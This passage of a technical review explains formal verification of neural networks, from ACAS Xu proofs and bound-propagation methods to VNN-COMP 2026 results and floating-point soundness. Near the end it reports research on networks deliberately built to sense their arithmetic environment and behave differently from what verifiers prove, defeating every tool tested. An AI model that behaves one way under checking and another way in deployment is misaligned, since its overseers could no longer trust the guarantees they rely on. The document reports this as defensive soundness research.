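# Formal verification of neural networks with multi-modal and structured inputs and outputs

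## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The idea comes from program verification, which the avionics industry uses on flight software. An early success came in 2017, with small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Most methods since then suit similar networks, whose input is a fixed-length list of numbers. Many networks in use today take photographs, sentences, graphs or several of these at once as input, and output boxes drawn on an image or written text. For these networks, it is often hard even to state the condition to be proved.

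### The formal problem

A neural network is a function f that maps n real numbers to m real numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the vector z from the layer before it, computes weighted sums Wz + b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training sets the weights W and offsets b, which then stay constant. Much of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), as the nonlinear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that has one weighted sum and one ReLU, and computes max(0, 2x + 1).

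A specification has two parts. The input set X is the collection of inputs that matter, and the output condition P is the requirement that the output must meet. The verification problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set it out, is to decide whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, meaning an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false. Showing that none exists proves the property. This is why the tools print "unsat" (unsatisfiable) when the property is true and "sat" (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample. For example, if f(x) = x + 1, the input set is every x up to 0.1, and the condition is that f(x) be at most 1, then x = 0.1 is a counterexample, since it gives 1.1. If the input set is instead every x up to 0, the property is true.

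The condition P has to be stated mathematically. Nobody can define what it means to recognise a cat correctly or translate a sentence well, and Albarghouthi notes that this is why people train networks for such tasks. P therefore states particular things that the network should always or never do. Albarghouthi is among those who think that finding the right statements is harder than proving them.

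### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed a table that assigns an advisory to each situation, but the table takes more than two gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Seven quantities describe a situation. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used, and the other five are that network's inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

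Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, and it requires that the network not answer "clear of conflict". With the upper limits of the system's operating range filled in, its input set is this:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
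| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians (almost opposite) |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

An input set of this shape, with a separate lower and upper limit for each coordinate, is called a box. If y₁ is the clear-of-conflict score and y₂ to y₅ are the other scores, a counterexample would be a point in the box that satisfies the four linear inequalities y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅. Katz and colleagues proved that no such point exists for any of the 42 networks to which the property applies.

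Some of the other properties were false, for different reasons. The second requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks because the specification was wrong. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The eighth property failed because a network differed from the original table, an error to be fixed by retraining.

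In 2017, proving the first of these ten properties on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the attempt on four more networks ran out of time. The same properties are now a routine exercise at VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition of neural network verifiers, where they make up 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and one time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

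### Why testing does not settle it

A test checks one input, but the box in the table contains infinitely many. Trying a hundred values for each of the five inputs would take ten billion runs and still leave the inputs between those values unchecked. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, even two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how much random testing can miss. Bak and Tran analysed the whole loop, in which the networks issue an advisory every second and the aircraft responds, under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. Working backwards from near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart at the same height), they usually needed under a minute to find a starting position that leads to one. They then ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random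 simulations. For encounters that begin with the aircraft at different heights, a batch contained 0.07 near-collisions on average, so at least 93 of the 100 batches must have contained none, even though the system had known faults.

Their result also shows a limit of the earlier proofs. The third property covers only one advisory at one moment, so a network can satisfy it and still steer the aircraft into danger over the following minute. In one encounter Bak and Tran found, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. They could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only for restricted speeds. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers only an aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185.

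### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that are all sound, though only some are complete. The incomplete methods gain speed by approximating. They compute a region that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. If the whole region satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the region violates it, the network may be able to produce those outputs or the approximation may have added them, so the method must return "unknown".

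Complete verification requires a lot of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

A verification tool may be sound only for an idealised program that computes with real numbers, whereas computers round, as Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. Katz and colleagues say that their own software's checks on rounding error raise confidence in its results but do not guarantee soundness. Tools also have ordinary bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, yet the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 results on the main track that were incorrect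 or lacked a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. A result that a tool reports as "proved" is therefore somewhat less certain than a theorem, and the organisers' longer-term aim is to make tools output proofs.

### Local robustness

For ACAS Xu, experts could specify which distances and speeds matter. Where nobody can supply such numbers, researchers mostly prove local robustness, which means that a classifier's predicted class stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of one example. Two common distances are L-infinity, the largest change in any single coordinate, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

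L-infinity and L2 distance give different measures of how small a change is. In the 784-pixel image, with each pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity distance and 2.8 in L2. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. A limit of 0.1 in L-infinity distance therefore allows the brightening but excludes the white dot, while a limit of 1 in L2 distance does the reverse. The points within a given L2 distance of an example form a ball. Those within a given L-infinity distance form a box, which is more convenient and is a large part of why that distance is so popular.

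Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five points of one ACAS Xu network. Near one point, they found a counterexample within distance 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. Near another, they proved robustness for distance 0.1, but the proof took four hours. Such proofs show only that the network's answer stays the same within the given distance, which can also be true of a wrong answer. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust.

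### A driving assistant

The model in *VGGDrive* (2026) is a different sort of system, an assistant that receives images from a car's cameras and a written instruction, and replies in text. On most of its benchmarks, it receives six images from around the car. One encoder turns the images into vectors, another does the same for the instruction, and the model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

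Images, text, sound and sensor readings are different modalities, or kinds of data. A vision-language model processes images and text together, and represents words, sentences and images as vectors of real numbers called embeddings. The instruction and the reply are also structured data, which means that their size may vary and that the relations between their parts matter as well as the parts themselves. For example, "let the van pass the bus" and "let the bus pass the van" contain the same words but give different instructions.

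The questions that had clear answers for ACAS Xu are harder to answer here, starting with what the input set is. An L-infinity box around the six images is a legitimate choice, but a small box contains little more than slightly noisy copies of the same scene. A safety engineer would rather cover this junction in any weather, or with a cyclist anywhere in it, but no simple formula defines which pixel values count as rain. For the instruction, the natural input set is every wording with the same meaning. Words are discrete, so there are no intermediate values between two of them as there are between 0 and 1. A rewording may also be longer than the original, so the input no longer has the fixed size n that the formal problem assumes.

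The output condition is no easier to specify, because "the reply is safe" is not an inequality between scores. One option is to ask narrow questions. *Lumos* (2025) asks vision-language models "Is a right turn possible?" in scenes where the road is clear, so the correct reply is always yes and a few lines of code could check it. A broader question, such as what the driver should do next, has many good replies and many bad ones, so checking them requires an oracle, a procedure that judges each reply. The oracle may be a list of keywords, a person or a second language model, and its mistakes carry over into the guarantee. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) warn of the same gap in ordinary program verification, where a proof shows that the program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the author's intention.

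Local robustness is an especially misleading condition for a vision-language model. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that six open-source models rely heavily on language patterns when they answer driving questions, and that they give confident decisions even without an image. Good benchmark scores hide this reliance. A model whose answers don't depend on the image is robust to every change in it, so a proof of its local robustness could be correct and succeed only because the image has no effect.

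### Three kinds of guarantee

A certificate is the guarantee that a method gives, together with the conditions under which it holds. For neural networks, there are three rather different kinds of guarantee, and the word "certified" alone does not specify which is meant.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a box-shaped set. If the verifier is sound, no input in that set violates the property being verified, so the guarantee is not probabilistic.

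Other methods add random noise to one input many times, count the network's answers, and conclude with, say, 99.9% confidence that no change to the input smaller than a certain distance alters the result of this vote. That result may differ from the network's answer without noise. The conclusion covers every point in the neighbourhood, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random samples were unrepresentative and the conclusion is false. For the driving assistant, a certificate like this would concern one moment's images and one instruction, and the next moment would need another.

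A bound on a network's failure rate still allows some failures. To obtain one, a tester draws inputs at random from a distribution, uses an oracle to judge the outputs, and infers an interval for the share that are acceptable. From 200 samples, *Lumos* certifies with 95% confidence that the model Qwen2-VL answers the right-turn question correctly between 78% and 88% of the time at noon in clear weather. A model that fails on one scene in five can satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that was sampled. For the same model and question in hard rain, the interval is 3% to 10%. It does not protect against an adversary either, who can deliberately choose inputs on which the model fails.

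## How the classic methods work and what they require of inputs and outputs

Proofs that cover every input in a set, like those for ACAS Xu, come from a small family of methods. Some search for a counterexample by solving equations and inequalities, and others compute limits on the values that each layer can take. The strongest tools now combine the two approaches. A network small enough to check by hand shows how they work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

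y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which never exceeds 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A general-purpose verifier does not have this shortcut and instead works with two neurons, whose values are z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ before the ReLU, and a₁ and a₂ after it.

### Constraint solving

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. To verify the example, the tool writes down everything that would be true of a counterexample:

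- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁
- a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = a₁ + a₂ and y > 1.5

All of these are linear except the two ReLU equations. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, solves linear systems quickly. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to handle the ReLU equations. The solver first replaces them with the limits they imply, here that a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 1. If this easier system has no solution, neither does the full one. In the example, it has the solution x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, which gives y = 2. But z₂ is then −1, so a₂ should be 0 and the counterexample is spurious.

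The solver now splits the problem on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁. Since z₂ = −z₁, z₂ cannot be positive, so a₂ = 0. That leaves y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 and contradicts y > 1.5. If z₁ ≤ 0, the same argument applies with the two neurons swapped. Both cases contradict y > 1.5, which proves the property.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the solver had to examine only two, because fixing one neuron also fixed the other. Such deductions keep the search manageable. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a current solver of this type. It recomputes the limits on every neuron for each new case, and it next splits on the ReLU that it estimates contributes most to the trial solution's errors.

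Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to trust. Isac and colleagues therefore made Marabou output its tree of cases and, for each final case, the multipliers that combine its linear constraints into a contradiction. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, adding up the equations gives y = x₁ − x₂, and the input limits give y ≤ 1. A separate, much simpler program can check sums like this. On ACAS Xu, producing these proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

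Mixed-integer programming states the same cases in another way, with a variable δ for each ReLU that must be either 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1, four inequalities are enough:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ δ,  a ≤ z + 1 − δ.

The second and fourth inequalities force a = z when δ = 1, and the first and third force a = 0 when δ = 0. An off-the-shelf optimiser can then maximise y, which gives 1. The constants in these inequalities come from the limits on z, so the tool has to compute them first, and the optimiser runs faster when the limits are tight.

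Both approaches assign one variable to each coordinate of the input, so the number of coordinates must be fixed before the solver starts. Linear constraints must define the input set, but it need not be a box. For example, the list above could also include x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2. The solver also adds the negation of the output condition to the system, so this condition must consist of linear inequalities too.

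### Interval propagation

Bound propagation computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Its simplest form gives every neuron an interval. A weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and smallest when these are reversed. In the example, z₁ is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and both z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. Both a₁ and a₂ therefore lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method returns "unknown".

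The value 2 would require x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ to equal 1 at the same time. Each interval is correct by itself, but the box they form contains combinations that the network cannot produce. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simpler example. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. In a real network, the neurons of a layer all depend on the same inputs, so such errors appear in every layer and accumulate. But the method is very fast, taking about as long as running the network twice.

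Interval propagation depends on the box more than any other method. It needs a fixed list of coordinates with a separate interval for each, so a tool must first enclose any other input set in a box. Sometimes this discards all the useful information. For example, the smallest box around the triangle x₁ ≥ x₂ is the whole square. At the output, the same rule about positive and negative weights gives the largest value of any linear function of the scores, so linear conditions are easy to check.

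### Linear relaxation

The two occurrences of x₁ in the example should cancel, but they cannot do so once the method has replaced x₁ with a pair of numbers. Linear relaxation keeps the formula instead. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU stays below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

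y ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 + (z₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ − x₂ + x₂ − x₁ + 2)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and this proves the property without any case splitting.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known algorithms of this kind. They are so similar that Wu and colleagues list them as one analysis. Both give each neuron a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. They then work backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its bounds until only the inputs remain. To find an upper limit on the output, they use a neuron's upper bound where its coefficient is positive and its lower bound where the coefficient is negative. A ReLU neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero.

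Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU, so any of them can serve as the lower bound. Setting α = 0 for both neurons in the example gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Setting α = 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives only y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. A later version, α-CROWN, tightens the final bound by adjusting these slopes in small steps with gradient ascent.

The same upper line is hidden in the mixed-integer encoding. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the inequalities a ≤ δ and a ≤ z + 1 − δ gives 2a ≤ z + 1. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

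After the last substitution, the method has a linear function of the inputs, c·x plus a constant, and must find its largest value over the input set. For a box, it sets each coordinate to its upper bound if the coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. For an L2 ball of radius ε around x₀, the maximum is c·x₀ + ε‖c‖₂ plus the constant, where ‖c‖₂ is the L2 length of c. For a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities, the method solves a linear program. The input set therefore doesn't have to be a box, but a linear function must be easy to optimise over it.

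Gaps in the input set do not tighten the bound, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. If x₁ could take only the values 0 and 1, the method would give the same bound as for the whole interval from 0 to 1.

The output condition also affects how much work a proof takes. Local robustness requires the correct class to score higher than every other class, so a classifier with 100 classes needs 99 linear bounds. The ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead only requires that some advisory score lower than "clear of conflict". One bound proves this if the same advisory scores lower throughout the box. If different advisories score lower in different parts of the box, the tool has to divide the box.

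### Zonotopes and star sets

Instead of two bounds, a tool can carry a whole set through the network and record how its coordinates depend on one another. A zonotope describes each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which varies independently between −1 and 1. For the inputs of the example,

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

Subtracting gives z₁ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ and z₂ = −0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. Weighted sums are always exact in this form, and x − x is 0, as it should be. For the ReLU, a common choice is to enclose the graph between two parallel lines, here z/2 and (z + 1)/2, and to let a new symbol stand for the position between them:

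a₁ = z₁/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4 and a₂ = z₂/2 + 1/4 + e₄/4.

In the sum, z₁ and z₂ cancel, which leaves y = 1/2 + e₃/4 + e₄/4. The limits of y are therefore 1/2 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 0 and 1/2 + (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle such as the half of the square where x₁ ≥ x₂. A star set can, because it allows linear inequalities between the symbols, in this case e₁ ≥ e₂. Star sets therefore let a tool compute the exact set of outputs. Whenever a ReLU's input could have either sign, the tool cuts the star in two, and the ReLU is linear on each part. In the example, this produces two triangles, one where y = x₁ − x₂ and one where y = x₂ − x₁, and y ranges from 0 to 1 on both. However, the number of stars may double at each ReLU, and finding a star's bounds requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope's bounds require only a sum. NNV, a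 star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, first tries approximate stars and computes exact ones only if those fail.

Zonotope and star-set methods also need a fixed number of coordinates, since each coordinate has its own row of coefficients. The input set must be a linearly transformed box (for zonotopes) or polytope (for star sets). Neither shape can represent an L2 ball exactly, so the tool has to enclose the ball in a larger zonotope or star set. Like the other methods, both check linear output conditions most easily.

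### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a problem, branch and bound divides it into cases and computes bounds for each. Even interval propagation can then prove the property in the example. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, then a₁ is at most 0.5 and a₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same bound, which is the required limit. Halving the range of x₂ as well produces four boxes, each with the bound y ≤ 1.

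Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives y ≤ 1 immediately, as it did for the SMT solver. The two halves are triangles, so this only works if the bounding method can use x₁ ≥ x₂ as an extra constraint. β-CROWN adds such constraints to linear bound propagation, and the leading verifier is named after its combination of α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

Where a tool splits can determine whether it proves a property. A slightly harder property of the example network is y ≤ x₁ + x₂, which is true because the distance between two nonnegative numbers is never more than their sum. Linear relaxation proves only y ≤ 1, which leaves a spurious counterexample at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the sum is 0. Dividing the input region into smaller boxes never removes this counterexample, because for a box with sides of length h at that corner, the relaxation gives only y ≤ h, and the sum at the corner is still 0. Splitting on the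 sign of x₁ − x₂ proves the property in one step. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is not negative, and the other half is similar.

Dividing the inputs also becomes impractical when there are many of them, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. When Marabou divides work between processors, by default it splits on the inputs if there are ten or fewer and on the neurons otherwise. Branch and bound on neurons is complete because, once a tool has fixed the state of every ReLU, each case is linear and a linear program settles it exactly.

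Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool at VNN-COMP 2026, suggest how much branching contributes. The tool searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits a problem. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while several tools with branching proved them all. In the main track, it proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

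Branch and bound has the same requirements as the bounding method it uses, and it must split the input set into pieces that this method accepts.

### Which requirements are essential

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the upper bound on y that each one finds in the example.

| Method | Needs, for each coordinate | Input set | Output condition | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
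| SMT solving | One variable | Linear inequalities | Linear inequalities, combined with "and" or "or" | Proves y ≤ 1.5 directly |
| Mixed-integer programming | One variable | Linear inequalities | Linear inequalities, combined with "and" or "or" | 1 |
| Interval propagation | One interval | Box | Linear inequalities | 2 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN, DeepPoly) | One coefficient | Any set over which a linear function is easy to optimise | Linear inequalities | 1 |
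| Zonotopes | One row of coefficients | Box, or a linear transformation of one | Linear inequalities | 1 |
| Star sets | One row of coefficients | Polytope, or a linear transformation of one | Linear inequalities | 1 |
| Branch and bound with intervals | One interval | Box, divided into smaller boxes | Linear inequalities | 1.5 with two boxes, 1 with four |

Every method in the table requires a fixed number of real coordinates. Networks that process sentences can handle inputs of any length, but a verifier cannot treat all lengths at once. Albarghouthi describes a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, as an infinite family of loop-free networks, one for each length. A tool can verify each of these networks separately up to some maximum length, but the proofs do not cover longer inputs.

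The use of boxes as input sets is mostly a convention. Of the 18 methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 14 accept only boxes and the other four accept polytopes. Some of these restrictions come from the software rather than the mathematics. The bounding methods need a region that contains the input set and over which they can compute bounds. A tool can always use a region larger than the input set, but it may then fail to prove a true property because of inputs outside the set.

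Linear output conditions are also largely a convention, because the user can move a more complicated condition into the network. If several linear functions of the output must all be at most zero, Liu and colleagues add two layers that compute the functions and take their maximum, so the verifier only has to check that the maximum is at most zero. One VNN-COMP benchmark does the same for power grids. Its networks predict how much electricity each generator should produce, and extra layers containing sines and cosines calculate how far the prediction violates physical and operating limits. The extra layers can make the bounds looser, and they can only compute conditions that have a definite formula.

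Adapting a problem to the tools sometimes changes what they verify. Another VNN-COMP benchmark concerns networks that find records in a database. In the original design, one network's output determines which of several others runs next. Verification tools handled this switch badly or not at all, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to do the whole job, and a proof about that network does not apply to the original system.

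The exact methods also require the ReLU function, because they depend on a finite number of linear cases. Smooth functions, including the softmax in a transformer's attention layers, have no such cases, so verifiers have to enclose them in approximate bounds.

### NP-completeness and the number of free inputs

Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. Given the state of each ReLU at a counterexample, a linear program can quickly confirm that a counterexample with those states exists. The problem is also at least as hard as any other whose solutions can be checked quickly, because networks can encode logical puzzles.

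One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes Boolean satisfiability problems as neural networks. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if the formula can be made true. These networks have just one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Four tools still solved all 100 instances, which have up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

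The difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes state along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and so on. Between these boundaries the whole network is linear. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a network with m neurons and d inputs has at most on the order of m^d linear regions, even though the neurons have 2^m possible combinations of states. In the two-input example, both neurons change state along the same line, x₁ = x₂, so there are two regions rather than four.

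The maximum number of regions depends strongly on the number of inputs, d. With two inputs, 100 neurons correspond to 100 lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, while the neurons have about 10³⁰ conceivable combinations of states. Doubling the number of neurons to 200 raises the maximum to 20,101, about four times as many. Keeping 100 neurons but increasing the number of inputs from two to ten raises it to about 19 trillion.

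For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit on the number of regions at roughly n^((L−1)d), where n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, L is the number of layers and d is the number of inputs. A verifier could visit every region and solve a linear program in each. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard logical puzzles are, Froese and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better in the worst case. The number of inputs and the number of layers appear in the exponent, while the width of the layers, which largely determines the number of weights, appears only in the base. Even with a constant number of inputs, verification remains NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

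Here, d counts only the inputs that are free to vary. If a specification lets one pixel of a large colour image vary and fixes the rest, d is three, however many weights the network has. One benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 contained networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools answered all 32 instances correctly. One of the five, SobolBox, did so only by sampling the inputs and searching for extreme outputs, so its "proved" answers are well-informed guesses.

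### VNN-COMP 2026

Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams took part with 13 tools. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

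A tool earns 10 points for a correct result, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero if it gives no answer in time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, even if it did not solve every instance. This gives every benchmark the same weight regardless of its size. The highest possible total in the main track was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Instances settled |
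|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

The leading tools mainly combine linear bound propagation or zonotopes with branch and bound, and run on graphics processors. The first three are also the tools that solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write Vibecheck over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track.

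The scoring can miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks reduce this problem. One is the set of logical puzzles, whose solutions are known in advance, and the other contains networks in which the creators hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

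### A large network and some harder small ones

VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition. Its benchmark has 18 instances, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The tools did less well on much smaller image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Pixel values | Settled by the best tool |
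|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Part of the explanation is how the benchmarks' creators chose the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images for which CROWN alone could prove robustness. A third benchmark has 60 instances from six small classifiers trained to be provably robust, including 18 that even α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. The best tool settled 38 of the 60. Such success rates depend on the selection as much as on the tools. When the benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on all 60,000 properties of the same six networks, only 5% reached the time limit.

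The size of the input set also affects how hard verification is. If the set is small, most ReLUs keep the same state throughout it, so they are exactly linear and the tool has to split only on the others, which are undecided. A huge network with few undecided ReLUs can be easier to verify than a small one with many. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, contains networks rewritten to have more undecided ReLUs while still computing the same functions, and this made the same properties harder to prove. SuperSimple, which does not branch, settled 52 of that benchmark's 120 instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

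The VGGNet16 result therefore shows that tools can compute useful bounds through a network of that size, but not that they could prove the network robust to larger changes.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The derivations above ignore rounding, which can make a computer's result depend on the order of the operations. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. A computer that evaluates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets the correct answer, 1, if it subtracts the large numbers first.

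Rounding inside the verifier is the easier problem. PyRAT has a mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the true real-number result. Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode does not run on GPUs and that users can turn it off for speed.

This still doesn't account for rounding in the network itself. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a correct bound on the real-number output may not contain the deployed program's output. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts the large numbers first gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds from left to right outputs 0. That difference could be used to switch on some other behaviour in a network.

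Szász and colleagues used this principle to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in different environments. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because these networks were built to be adversarial, the result doesn't imply that ordinary trained networks often violate proved properties, but it matters to anyone who receives a network from an untrusted source. They also argue that bounding the deployed program's output is much harder computationally. Marabou's proofs do not solve this problem, since they confirm the verifier's reasoning about the network but not the behaviour of the hardware that runs it.

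The competition has faced the same gap. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the input set. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and computed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If that output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools for having reported a proof. These rules make the judgements repeatable, though a borderline counterexample may still be valid on one machine and not on another.

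## Text and graphs: inputs that are discrete and vary in size

The classic methods need inputs with a fixed number of coordinates, and most work with sets in which each coordinate varies continuously. Sentences and graphs are discrete and vary in size, so a verifier has to replace the ones being checked with a set of vectors, and its result applies to those vectors.

### Why a sentence has no small neighbourhood

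Brightening a pixel by 0.01 gives another picture of the same scene. A sentence can't be changed by such a small amount, because the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Almost none of the points between the embeddings of two words correspond to a word.

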